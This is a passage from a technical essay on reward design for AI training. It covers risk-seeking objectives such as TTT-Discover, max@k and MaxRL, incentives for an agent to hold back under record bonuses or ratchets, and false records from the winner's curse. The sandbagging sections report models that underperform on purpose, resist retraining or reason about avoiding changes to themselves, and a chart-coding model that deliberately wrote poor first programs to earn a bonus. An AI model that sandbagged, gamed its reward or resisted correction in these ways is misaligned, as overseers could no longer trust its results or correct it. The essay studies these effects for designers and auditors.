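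The credit has the same form as a best-so-far reward, except that it uses a threshold from the current batch instead of the record. A formula just below the threshold contributes nothing to the network's training, however promising it is.

### Moving from the average to the maximum

A smoother method gives every attempt some weight but raises the weight exponentially with the score. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, use it in TTT-Discover, a system that keeps training a language model while the model works on a single problem. For attempts that begin from the same starting solution, the objective is

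$$J_\beta = \log E\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

and the update gives an attempt with score R the weight

$$w = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{E\left[e^{\beta R}\right]}$$

These weights average 1. The algorithm subtracts 1 from each, so attempts with an above-average weight become more likely and the rest become less likely.

The temperature setting β controls how strongly the objective favours high scores. Dividing $J_\beta$ by β puts it on the same scale as the scores themselves. When β is small, the result is approximately

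$$\text{mean} + \frac{\beta}{2} \times \text{variance}$$

so the policy earns a bonus for spread, where a cautious investor would subtract a penalty. The erratic policy above has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, and it overtakes the steady policy when β passes about 0.08. As β grows without limit, only the highest possible score matters.

The next table applies the formula to a group of four attempts that score 0, 4, 6 and 10.

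| β | Objective on the score scale | Share of weight on the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 5.0 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 39% |
| 0.42 | 7.3 | 78% |
| 1 | 8.6 | 98% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 100% |

No single value of β suits a whole training run. Early on, one lucky attempt may score far above the rest, and a high β lets it dominate the update and destabilize training. Later, improvements become small. If the four scores were 10.00, 10.04, 10.06 and 10.10, a β of 0.42 would give the best attempt only 25.5% of the weight, compared with 25% under equal weighting, so the model would learn almost nothing from it.

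Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore choose β afresh for each group. They write q for an attempt's share of the total weight in a group of N attempts, and raise β until

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} q_n \ln(N q_n) = \ln 2$$

The left side measures how far the weights are from equal. It also equals ln 2 when half the attempts share the weight equally and the other half get none, so the rule allows about as much concentration as dropping the bottom half would. The rule gives a β of 0.42 for the scores 0, 4, 6 and 10, and a β of 42 for the four scores near 10, which restores the same weights. In a group of 64, no single attempt can receive more than about 31% of the weight, however far ahead it is.

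A drawback of the same property is that when several attempts are equally good and their scores differ only because of measurement noise, the rule magnifies the noise until it looks like a real difference. An auditor should therefore compare the spread of scores in a group with the spread from measuring one solution repeatedly.

### What TTT-Discover found

In each main run, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps. The model made 512 attempts per step, in eight groups of 64. All the attempts in a group began from the same earlier solution. The system favoured starting solutions that had led to the best results, with a bonus for those it had rarely tried. A typical run cost about $500.

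Each result was compared with the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model without any training, as many attempts as a full run uses. The two kernels in the table are programs for a matrix operation at the core of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The Erdős problem is to find the lowest provable bound on a quantity in number theory.

| Problem | Best human | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
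|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel on an H100 chip, microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Kernel on an A100 chip, microseconds | 4,531 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| Erdős minimum overlap, upper bound | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| Programming contest score (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

The H100 kernel took 15% less time than the best human entry, while the untrained model's best attempt was slower than the fifth-placed human's. Training mattered less on the Erdős problem, where repeated sampling alone beat the best human bound. In the programming contest, the run started from an earlier AI agent's program, which would have placed fifth. TTT-Discover did not beat the existing record on a second inequality problem, and its kernels for another operation were no faster than the best human one.

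These results reflect both a new objective and the reuse of earlier solutions. A further test on the H100 kernel separates the two effects. Its times differ slightly from those above because they come from the researchers' own timer.

| Training objective | Reuses earlier solutions? | Best time, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adaptive β | Yes | 1,203 |
| Exponential, β fixed at 2 | Yes | 1,484 |
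| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Exponential, adaptive β | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| No training | No | 5,352 |

When the model could reuse its earlier successes, the risk-seeking exponential objective cut the best time by 39% compared with average reward. Training on average reward barely improved on no training at all. Without reuse, changing the objective saved only 1%.

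Each runtime is for the single best kernel from one version of the method, so luck may explain part of the differences between versions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also acknowledge that more tuning could improve the weaker versions.

### Training for the best of k

When a user will make a known number of attempts, a designer can train for max@k directly. The simplest way is to draw k answers and give each one the best score among them. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting problem "hitchhiking", because a bad answer gets the same score as a good one drawn with it. In their tests, this method did worse as k increased.

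Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, average over many groups instead. The model answers each question n times, and the algorithm sorts the scores from the lowest, $r_1$, to the highest, $r_n$. For k of at least 2, answer i then receives the credit

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\left[\binom{i-1}{k-1}r_i + \sum_{j=\max(i+1,\,k)}^{n}\binom{j-2}{k-2}r_j\right]$$

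The expression $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ answers from $a$, or zero if $b > a$. The first term counts the groups of $k$ in which answer $i$ is the best. The sum counts the groups that also contain a better answer, $j$. An answer's credit is therefore the total of the best score from each group that contains it, divided by the number of possible groups.

With the earlier scores of 0, 4, 6 and 10 and k equal to 2, there are six possible pairs. Each answer's credit is the sum of the best scores in its three pairs, divided by six. The answer that scored 10 is the best in all of its pairs, so its credit is 30/6, or 5. The answer that scored 6 is in pairs with best scores of 6, 6 and 10, so its credit is 22/6, or about 3.67. The answers that scored 0 and 4 each receive 3.33. Subtracting the average credit of 3.83 leaves 1.17, −0.17, −0.5 and −0.5, from the highest score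 to the lowest. The algorithm then makes answers with positive credit more likely and the others less likely.

Walder and Karkhanis derived the same estimator earlier. Bagirov and colleagues extend it to training that updates the model several times on one batch of answers, and they correct for how much the model has changed since generating that batch.

The table compares the credit that four methods would give the same four attempts, scaled so that the best attempt always receives 1. The third column shows the credit Zhang and colleagues use, which is the expected improvement within the batch, here the average excess over one other attempt.

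| Score | Ordinary training | Excess over one other | max@2, average subtracted | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 0.20 | −0.43 | −0.08 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.43 | −0.10 |

The score of 6 is above the group's average of 5, so ordinary training encourages it. The last two methods discourage it, because an above-average attempt is of little use when a better one exists. These methods are risk-seeking because they penalize a 0 much less than ordinary training does, relative to their reward for the best attempt.

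Zhang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model with k set to 1, 2, 4 or 8 and tested it on five sets of problems. For a given number of test attempts, the model trained with the matching k tended to score best. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, training with k = 1 gave the best single-attempt score, and training with k = 8 gave the best score over eight attempts.

Bagirov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on contest problems, sampling eight answers per problem and scoring each by the fraction of tests it passed. The table shows the results on new problems from the same collection. Unless stated otherwise, the models went through the training problems once, and both kinds of training used the same number of updates per batch.

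| Model | One attempt | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.317 | 0.710 |
| Ordinary training | 0.401 | 0.701 |
| Ordinary training, four passes | 0.404 | 0.703 |
| max@k training | 0.370 | 0.718 |

Ordinary training raised the single-attempt score and slightly lowered the best-of-128 score. Training for max@k raised both, but its single-attempt score was 0.031 lower than ordinary training's, while its best-of-128 score was 0.017 higher. On LiveCodeBench, another set of coding problems, ordinary training with four passes scored 0.627 at 128 attempts, compared with 0.616 for the max@k model. A designer should therefore try longer ordinary training before concluding that a task needs a risk-seeking objective.

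### When the single attempt suffers

The loss on single attempts follows from the mathematics of pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A small increase in p therefore raises pass@k by

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

times that increase. With k at 8, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time counts 5.6 times as much as in ordinary training, while a problem that it solves half the time counts only 0.06 times as much. The two objectives give equal weight at a success rate of about 26%. Above that, pass@8 training cares less about making the model reliable.

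Zhang and colleagues defend this as a sensible use of effort, since a model that is right half the time will almost certainly succeed within ten attempts. Their argument holds if users make ten attempts and can recognize the right answer, but a user who sees only one answer from that model will get a wrong one half the time.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an objective that favours hard problems without neglecting easy ones. Its method, MaxRL, starts from the logarithm of the success rate, which is an infinite sum over different numbers of attempts:

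$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Each term is the chance that k attempts all fail, divided by k. Keeping the first T terms gives an objective that rewards success over one attempt, two attempts and so on up to T, with decreasing emphasis. A small increase in p then counts

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}$$

times as much as in ordinary training. The next table gives the weights with k and T both set to 16.

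| Success rate | Ordinary training | pass@16 | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 7.4 | 11.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.0005 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | Almost 0 | 1.1 |

The MaxRL weight never falls below 1, so training always pushes the model to become more reliable. The method needs only a small change to existing code. GRPO, a common training method for language models, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. MaxRL divides by the average instead.

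The method's designers tested it on a small maze-solving model, with 128 attempts per maze during training. They compared it with GRPO and with PKPO, Walder and Karkhanis's method for optimizing pass@k directly, with k set to 16. The figures are percentages of mazes solved.

| Method | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 41.3 | 43.0 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
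| MaxRL | 84.4 | 92.2 | 94.3 |

PKPO lost by more than 15 points even at 16 attempts, the number it had trained for. A policy with the highest possible pass@16 could not have lost on that measure, so the training must have failed to find one. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* attributes the failure to a loss of variety, because extra attempts hardly raised PKPO's score. The weights suggest that PKPO could get stuck because a maze the model usually solves has almost no effect on pass@16 training, and a maze it never solves provides no successful attempt to learn from.

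Direct pass@k training still did far better than GRPO in this test, even on a single attempt. Training for pass@k can therefore lower single-attempt performance, but it does not always do so.

On mathematics problems, models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters reached similar or better single-attempt scores with MaxRL than with GRPO. They also needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts to reach the same many-attempt score, if a perfect checker picked the right answer. But MaxRL relies on right-or-wrong scoring, so it doesn't directly apply to a search for the fastest kernel. TTT-Discover instead needs scores that vary continuously.

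### Rare payoffs need more attempts

A risk-seeking objective depends on rare results. If one attempt in 1,000 produces a breakthrough, a group of 64 attempts has a 6% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 512 has a 40% chance. Most updates then include no breakthrough, and the rest depend heavily on one or two attempts. Consistent with this, Poiani and colleagues prove that the necessary number of samples grows with the number of attempts.

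Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by fixing k at 4 and varying the number of answers per question from 4 to 32. Four answers gave the worst results and 32 the best. With four answers there is only one possible group of four, so the estimate is crude. They recommend at least 2k answers per question, and more if the budget allows.

Partial credit also helps. When Bagirov and colleagues trained a model in the ordinary way and rewarded it only for passing every test, its rate of fully correct answers on one attempt fell from 21.1% to 9.2%. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed raised it to 25.7%. TTT-Discover starts its attempts from good earlier solutions, which makes further improvement more likely.

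Later in 2026, Takashiro and colleagues addressed the noise in the estimates. Credit based on excess over other attempts is never negative, so even a below-average answer can become more likely just because it appeared in the batch. They subtract a baseline, which makes the credits in a batch sum to zero. An answer's credit is then the average best score of groups that include it minus the average best score of groups that exclude it. For the answer that scored 10 in the earlier example, with k at 2, this is 10 − 5.33 = 4.67.

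On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this reduced the variance of the updates by 77.4% on average compared with PKPO. Average scores over 256 attempts rose by 2.4% on that model and by 5.2% on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

Zhang and colleagues argue instead that credits should never be negative, because pushing an answer's probability down can produce extreme updates and make training less stable. The results of Bagirov and colleagues favour subtracting an average, which allows negative credits. They compared two versions of max@k training that differed only in this step. On a set of basic Python problems, the model scored 0.619 for the best of 128 before training. It scored 0.673 after training with the average subtracted, and 0.484 after training with credits that are never negative. Some of the poor results for max@k training may therefore come from the estimator rather than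 the objective.

However, a better estimator cannot produce a breakthrough that was never sampled. If a search finds no exceptional results, the designer needs more attempts, better starting points or a score that gives more partial credit.

### Too much weight on the winners

Favouring the best attempts can also narrow the search. If one early success receives nearly all the weight, the model may produce variations on it and stop trying other ideas. Bagirov and colleagues tested five versions of max@k training. On the contest problems, four of them produced models whose best of 128 attempts scored lower than the untrained model's.

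Ordinary training also narrows the search, because it favours answers that are reliably good. Zhang and colleagues found in their experiments that training with a higher k kept the model's answers more varied. Under pass@k, a problem that the model already solves often enough has little weight, so training does not keep pushing the model towards the solution it already produces most often. The danger of narrowing is greatest when scores are continuous and one attempt can score far above the others.

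TTT-Discover guards against this in three ways. It limits how concentrated the weight in each group can become, penalizes the model for moving far from its original behaviour, and returns to starting solutions that it has rarely tried. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the last of these on the H100 kernel by replacing their selection rule with one that mostly reused the best solution and occasionally picked another. The best runtime rose from 1,203 to 1,329 microseconds. They report that a lack of exploration caused more trouble on other problems in early experiments.

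### Four questions for the designer

These results suggest four questions to ask before choosing a risk-seeking objective:

1. Are failed attempts harmless?
2. Does someone check the winning result independently?
3. Does the user keep only the best result?
4. Will anyone reuse the trained policy where its average matters?

Risk-seeking training is suitable if the first three answers are yes and the fourth is no. If the first answer is no, failures harm someone, and these objectives largely ignore failures. If the second is no, a result can be chosen as the best because of a measurement error. If the user does not keep only the best result, the average matters. For example, a hedge fund's investors cannot discard a manager's bad years and keep the good ones.

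If the answer to the fourth question is yes, the designer can compromise by matching k to the number of attempts that users will make, or by using an objective such as MaxRL that still rewards reliability. Another option is to train a temporary copy for the search and discard it afterwards. TTT-Discover makes this easy because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

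| Question | Kernel search | Coding assistant | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are failed attempts harmless? | Yes, in isolation | Only in isolation | No |
| Does someone check the winner independently? | Yes | In part, with tests | Seldom before it acts |
| Does the user keep only the best result? | Yes | Only if the tool filters several answers | No |
| Will anyone reuse the policy where its average matters? | No | Yes | Yes |

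The kernel search passes all four. A slow or broken kernel wastes only computing time, and the user needs the fastest correct program, not the model that wrote it. The independent check still needs care, because the contest organizers who reviewed TTT-Discover's kernels noted that the kernels store some intermediate values at reduced precision. The contest rules allow this, but it could cause numerical errors in a full application. Before adopting such a kernel, an engineer should run it inside the real program as well as on the contest's tests.

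For a coding assistant, the answer depends on whether attempts are filtered before the user sees them. If the tool writes eight candidate programs in isolation, runs good tests on all of them and shows only the best, training with k near 8 matches its use. If the user sees the first answer, the drop in single-attempt score from 0.401 to 0.370 in the contest experiment matters more than the gain at 128 attempts. An assistant that edits files or runs commands on a live system also fails the first question, because a bad attempt can do damage before anyone selects a better one. Most assistants serve both kinds of user, so a designer should measure both single-attempt and many-attempt scores and set a minimum for the first.

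The designer of a robot that carries objects through a warehouse should train it for its average performance rather than its best run, and add a penalty for dangerous failures. The robot has to perform the task every time, and it cannot undo a fall. Failures in a simulator are harmless, so risk-seeking search there can be a good way to discover a new movement. The designer should then test that movement many times from different starting positions, and train the policy that will control the real robot on its average performance.

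## Finding incentives to hold back

An agent that could score 10 today may earn more reward by scoring 1 today and saving the rest for later. This incentive has little to do with how much risk the agent takes, so an auditor has to check for it separately. The causes to look for are a fixed bonus per record, a standard that rises with the agent's results, and a starting level taken from its early performance.

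### A fixed bonus for each record

Suppose an agent can raise its score from 0 to 10, and each new record earns a reward of 1, whatever its size. Reaching 10 in one jump earns 1, while reaching it in ten steps of 1 earns 10. If the reward is instead the size of the gain, both routes earn 10 before discounting, which favours the jump.

| Reward rule | One jump of 10 | Ten steps of 1 | Ten steps, discount factor 0.9 |
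|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per record | 1 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Size of the gain | 10 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Size of the gain, capped at 1 per step | 1 | 10 | 6.5 |

The case in the last row is easy to miss because the written reward rule doesn't change. Training programs often cap each reward to keep learning stable, and the cap can turn a reward based on the size of each improvement into a fixed bonus for each new record.

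Some schemes pay for size and add a small bonus b for each record. The agent can then leave a small part of a gain, ε, for the next step and collect a second bonus. The delay costs it (1 − γ)ε and the extra bonus is worth γb, where γ is the discount factor, so holding back pays if

$$\gamma b > (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon$$

This assumes that the agent would not otherwise set a record on the next step. If b is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the agent gains by holding back any amount up to 0.9 points. If γ is 0.99 instead, the limit is 9.9 points.

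Rewarding relative gains has the same weakness. One of the program-writing loops described earlier rewards each new program with 1 minus the ratio of the new error to the old. Cutting the error from 1.0 to 0.1 in one step earns 0.9, while reaching 0.1 in ten steps that each cut the error by about 21% earns a total of 2.06. If the reward were the fall in the logarithm of the error, both routes would earn the same.

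With milestones, the designer chooses the stages, so the agent cannot divide them more finely. But the code may reward only the stage the agent lands on. An agent that jumps straight to the tenth stage then gets one reward instead of ten, so it would do better to stop at each stage. An auditor can find all these faults by running the reward code on made-up score sequences that reach the same final score in one, two and ten steps.

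The pole vaulter Sergei Bubka is a well-known example of someone paid this way. Sports Illustrated's *A Sky-high Milestone* (1991) describes how he raised the world record centimetre by centimetre, each time collecting a bonus from the Soviet sports authorities and far larger fees from meet promoters and sponsors. A manager who sometimes acted as his agent said he had "learned to slice the bacon very thin". In March 1991 he raised the indoor record from 6.08 to 6.10 metres, reportedly for as much as $50,000 on top of his appearance fee. The Moscow Times' *'Flying Ukrainian' Vaults to New World Mark* reports that he won a $130,000 Ferrari in 1994 for adding a centimetre to the outdoor record. European Athletics reports that he then chose to stop there, as he had after earlier records.

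These accounts don't prove that he could have jumped higher on those days. A week before the 1991 record, he failed three times at a record height in Seville, and some observers decided he had missed on purpose to be paid more elsewhere. The same manager disagreed, because a record at a world championship would also have been worth a lot of money.

### A standard that rises with results

Economists first studied the ratchet effect in planned economies, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes a trade-off in which a better result earns more now but leads to more ambitious targets later. He models a firm that plans over many periods under an explicit rule for setting targets.

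A simple rule of this kind shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a manager earns 1 for each unit above the target, and after each period the target moves a fraction λ of the way towards the latest result. An extra unit earns 1 now, but it raises the next target by λ, the one after by λ(1 − λ), and so on. If the manager stays above his targets, the extra unit is worth

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma\lambda}$$

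With γ at 0.9 and λ at 0.5, this comes to 0.18. The manager will therefore refuse any extra unit that requires more than 0.18 in effort, although he would accept up to 1 if the target never moved.

The value of the extra unit falls but never becomes negative, so a manager who didn't mind the effort would still do his best. The same is true of most learning agents, because trying harder doesn't reduce their reward unless the designer penalizes time, energy or length of output. A best-so-far reward based on the size of each improvement also gives no reason to hold back, because a higher early score can't reduce the total reward. An auditor should look for penalties elsewhere in the formula, because even a small penalty per step may outweigh the remaining incentive to improve.

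Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, argue that planners seldom commit to a rule for revising targets. In their model, a firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, but the planner can only guess this from the firm's output. After one period, the planner uses what it has learned to set new terms.

For example, suppose the planner in their model pays a firm 1 per unit and takes a fixed charge. Producing y units costs a less productive firm y²/2 and a more productive one y²/4. The less productive firm does best to make 1 unit, for a profit of 0.5 before the charge, and the planner sets the charge at 0.5 so that the firm just breaks even. Under the same terms, the more productive firm does best to make 2 units and keeps 0.5 after the charge. If it makes only 1 unit to look less productive, it keeps 0.25.

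The firm therefore loses 0.25 in the first period by hiding its ability. If the planner sees 2 units, it raises the charge to 1 and leaves the firm nothing in the second period. If the planner sees 1 unit and believes the firm is less productive, the charge stays at 0.5 and the firm keeps 0.5. The firm gains overall from hiding if it values a second-period gain more than half as much as an equal gain in the first period.

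The planner's belief also depends on how firms behave. If every productive firm hid, low output would no longer show that a firm was unproductive, and the planner would offer a smaller payment per unit. Depending on the parameters, productive firms always hide, never hide, or hide some of the time. Freixas and colleagues show that, in well-behaved cases, the planner should pay at least as much per unit in the first period as it would if there were no second period. A higher payment makes hiding cost the firm more. In the example, doubling the payment raises that cost from 0.25 to 1.

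A best-so-far reward written into code is a rule fixed in advance, like Weitzman's. A designer who studies an agent's results and then tightens its targets is closer to the planner who can't commit to one. But the agent would have an incentive to hide its ability only if its training objective included rewards earned after the targets changed.

People respond to such incentives in experiments. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, observed substantial ratchet effects, which nearly disappeared when they introduced competition in the labour market. Evidence from real firms is less certain. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, use a model of target setting to show that earlier tests could find a ratchet effect where none existed.

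### Beating the high-water mark by a little

A high-water mark also rises with results, and Braun and Roche conclude that a manager does best to beat it often and by small amounts, because the fee comes out of the fund but the new mark is set at the fund's value before the fee. Suppose the mark is 100 and the fee is 20% of any gain above it. A manager who beats the mark by 10 takes a fee of 2, which leaves the fund at 108 and the mark at 110, so the fund has to grow by 1.9% to reach the mark again. If the manager beats the mark by 50, the fund is left at 140 and the mark at 150, so the fund has to grow by 7.1%.

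In their model, the manager takes less risk near the mark, and even less when the performance fee is higher. He does not conceal returns he has already made. Braun and Roche add that small steps smooth his income.

This reason applies only if the fund records its mark before deducting the manager's fee, because the fee then leaves the fund below its mark. In the four-year example at the start, the fund records its mark after fees, so it stands exactly at its mark once the manager has taken his fee. A learning agent's reward is not deducted from its score, so the agent has no such gap to make up. Finance therefore offers little reason to expect small steps from an agent rewarded by the size of its gains.

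The data also only partly support the model. Braun and Roche studied 6,267 funds between 1976 and 2013. On average, a fund that beat its mark did so by 12.7% and took 1.22 years to reach it again. A fund that started 10 percentage points further below its mark beat it by about 4.6 points more when it succeeded. This fits a manager who rations gains by taking small steps near the mark. But returns were also more volatile further below the mark, which could produce larger jumps even if managers were not rationing gains. The model more directly predicts that a higher performance fee makes managers more cautious, but this prediction failed. Risk rose slightly with the fee, though that result was not robust.

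### A starting level the agent can lower

An agent rewarded for progress can earn more by finishing higher or by starting lower. Suppose its first score sets the baseline and it earns the amount by which its second score is higher. Scores of 80 and then 84 earn 4, while scores of 0 and then 84 earn 84. If the first score also earns reward, measured from a fixed zero, both pairs earn 84 in total and the agent has no incentive to hold back on its first attempt.

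Averaging more results does not remove the incentive to hold back. Suppose the average score of the first 10 episodes sets a baseline, and the reward in each of the next 100 episodes is the score minus that baseline. Scoring 1 point lower in each of the first 10 episodes then adds 100 points of reward later. Even if the agent is also rewarded for its scores in the early episodes, it loses only 10 points to gain those 100.

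Periodic resets can bring the incentive back after the designer has fixed the first baseline. Suppose the record drops to the agent's current score at the end of each period. An agent that climbs from 0 to 10 and stays there earns 10 in total. If it can fall back to 0 just before each reset and climb again, it earns 10 in every period, or 50 in five. This is the same loop as the bicycle riding in circles, except that the agent is rewarded once per period. A reset doesn't create this incentive if the environment also returns the agent to a fixed starting point, as Sonic's levels do, because the agent can't choose where it starts.

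Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *MM-ReCoder*) trained a model to write code that reproduces a picture of a chart, and found that it learned to write a poor first program. The model wrote a program, received the chart it produced, and then revised the program. The reward was the second program's score, and one version added a fixed bonus of 0.1 if the second program scored higher than the first. Training scores ranged from 0 to 1, but the table gives test scores out of 100.

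| Reward | First score | Second score | Charts improved by revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second score only | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% |
| Second score plus bonus | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% |
| Second score, half the first score, plus bonus | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% |

With the bonus, the first score fell by 15 points and the second hardly changed. The share of first programs that ran fell from 91.8% to 64.5%. A designer watching only the final score would have missed this decline, and the improvement rate would have made the bonus look like a great success.

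Tang and colleagues describe the model as "intentionally producing extremely poor first-turn outputs". Training can produce this pattern without any plan by the model, because if poor first programs earn the bonus more often, they become more common.

Counting half of the first score restored the quality of the first programs, but it didn't fully remove the incentive to hold back. Lowering the first score by 0.05 would reduce the reward by 0.025 and could earn the 0.1 bonus. The model did not learn to do this, so a flaw in the reward formula is not always one that a model learns to exploit. In 56% of cases, it repeated its first program.

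Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, also warn that a model rewarded only for the change in score may degrade its first answer. Their own reward adds back half of the first score, so the total is the second score minus half of the first. A worse first answer still raises the reward if each point lost on it lowers the second score by less than half a point. They nevertheless report better first answers after training. One possible reason is that small models tend to repeat themselves, so a bad first answer usually leads to a bad second one. Before training, when their model's second answer was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first in 93% of cases.

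The earlier method in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the second attempt a bonus of α times the change in score, with α ideally above 1. If training credits the first attempt with the total reward for both attempts, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more than two right answers. According to Cho and colleagues, the method guards against this by strongly penalizing changes to the first answer during the initial stage of training.

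Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, train a model to answer a question, argue against its answer and then give a final one. They report that the model became better at judging challenges without its first answers becoming less accurate. Their reward gives 1 point for a right first answer and 1 for a right final answer. A right final answer earns 2 points instead if both the first answer and the counterargument were wrong. Deliberately getting the first answer wrong can therefore earn at most the same 2 points as two right answers, and it risks a wrong final answer.

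An auditor can make this comparison for any such scheme by calculating the reward for two right attempts and for a wrong attempt followed by a right one. The table assumes that training credits both attempts with the total reward, and it leaves out penalties and smaller terms.

| Scheme | Right twice | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score only | 0 | 1 |
| Cho and colleagues | 0.5 | 1 |
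| *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, with α at 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Tang and colleagues, bonus only | 1 | 1.1 |
| Tang and colleagues, half the first score counted | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Abbasloo and Cheng | 2 | 1 or 2 |

The auditor should also try a first score only slightly below the second, since the fifth row looks safe until the shortfall is small.

### What studies of sandbagging add

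Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that frontier language models can underperform selectively when told to, and that some have done so without being told. In its own tests, however, small models told to do badly tended to favour answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the right ones, so they may not have been using what they knew.

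Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) studied in *Exploration Hacking* whether a model can hold back during reinforcement learning to influence what the training teaches it. They trained models to underperform on certain tasks, and some of these models then resisted further training meant to restore the ability. One kept its performance down for more than 500 training steps, while a model that had only been told to underperform recovered within 100. Resistance was harder when the reward gave partial credit, because some attempts still scored higher than others and training could build on the better ones.

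Jang and colleagues also tested frontier models that had not been trained to hold back. When given little information about their training, these models mostly answered honestly or underperformed for other reasons, such as safety. When given more, some reasoned openly about avoiding changes to themselves and performed worse. In a test where 12 models could find the information in files, between 18% and 23% of responses did this, depending on how much the files revealed. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models can hold back but do not naturally tend to, and they leave open which incentives would make the behaviour arise on its own.

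These results show that models can underperform, but not that they learned to do so from a reward for records. The incentive is also different. A model that resists training usually gives up reward, so ordinary training works against the resistance. An agent that rations its records would earn more reward, so training would strengthen the habit, even if the agent had no goal of its own and didn't know it was being trained.

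No published experiment appears to show an agent splitting a gain it could have made at once into a series of records. The closest documented case is the chart-writing model, which learned to lower its earlier score because it received a bonus for beating that score.

Most current designs make holding back unlikely. The record usually resets with each episode, and training counts only rewards from that episode, so an agent gains nothing by saving a result for the next one. Short episodes leave little time to spread out records, and discounting favours early gains when the reward depends on the size of the gain. An agent also needs fine control over its score, which is difficult when results are noisy. When several agents share a record, one may claim a gain that another holds back. This may discourage rationing, much as competition did in the experiments with people, although nobody seems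 to have tested it on agents.

Rationing becomes more likely when the record persists across episodes, each new record earns a fixed bonus, and the training objective covers the whole series. A language model might also ration its results without being trained on the reward, if it could read the rule and aimed to increase the total. For example, an assistant that improves the same program over many sessions, keeps notes between them, and is told that each improvement earns a bonus would have both the means and the incentive to save some improvements for later sessions.

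## Telling real records from false ones

A best-so-far scheme can credit progress that never happened, because it keeps the highest score regardless of what produced it. The score may be due to chance, or the agent may have sought noisy measurements because noise makes a new record more likely, or it may have found a flaw in the scoring. Each cause needs a different check. Rerunning the winning attempt exposes a lucky score, but a flaw in the scoring will usually raise the second score as much as the first.

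### Why the best score is usually too high

Suppose an agent proposes 100 equally good programs, and measurement error moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of s. The errors roughly cancel across all 100 programs, but the highest score is on average about 2.5s too high, and a keep-if-better loop keeps the program with that score. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates the value of a prize tends to win the auction.

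| Equally good candidates | Average error of the best score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0s |
| 16 | 1.8s |
| 100 | 2.5s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s |

Real candidates also differ in quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding to this case. Let q be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, and κ the multiple of s in the table. The candidate with the best score then appears to beat the average candidate by

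$$\kappa\sqrt{q^2+s^2}$$

and only a fraction q²/(q² + s²) of that lead is real. The next table applies this to 100 candidates with s equal to 1.

| Spread of true quality, q | Apparent lead of the best | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 0.8 |

Late in a search, most proposals are small variations on the current best, so q is small and luck accounts for most of each new record.

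A loop can even record progress while its program gets worse. Suppose every proposal makes the program worse by s, and the measured change has a random, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The loop still accepts 16% of these proposals, because the error is sometimes positive and larger than s. Accepted changes appear to improve the program by about 0.5s on average, but each one makes it worse by s.

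Under a best-so-far reward, the agent keeps what it earned from a lucky record, and the inflated record then makes later rewards harder to earn. If the record is 10 but the true score of the program that set it is 7.5, an agent that raises the program's true score to 9 will usually earn nothing.

### Gains that disappeared on new data

Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for answering questions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 questions. They also scored the resulting instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. The loop's final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on those 600 when the fixed set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

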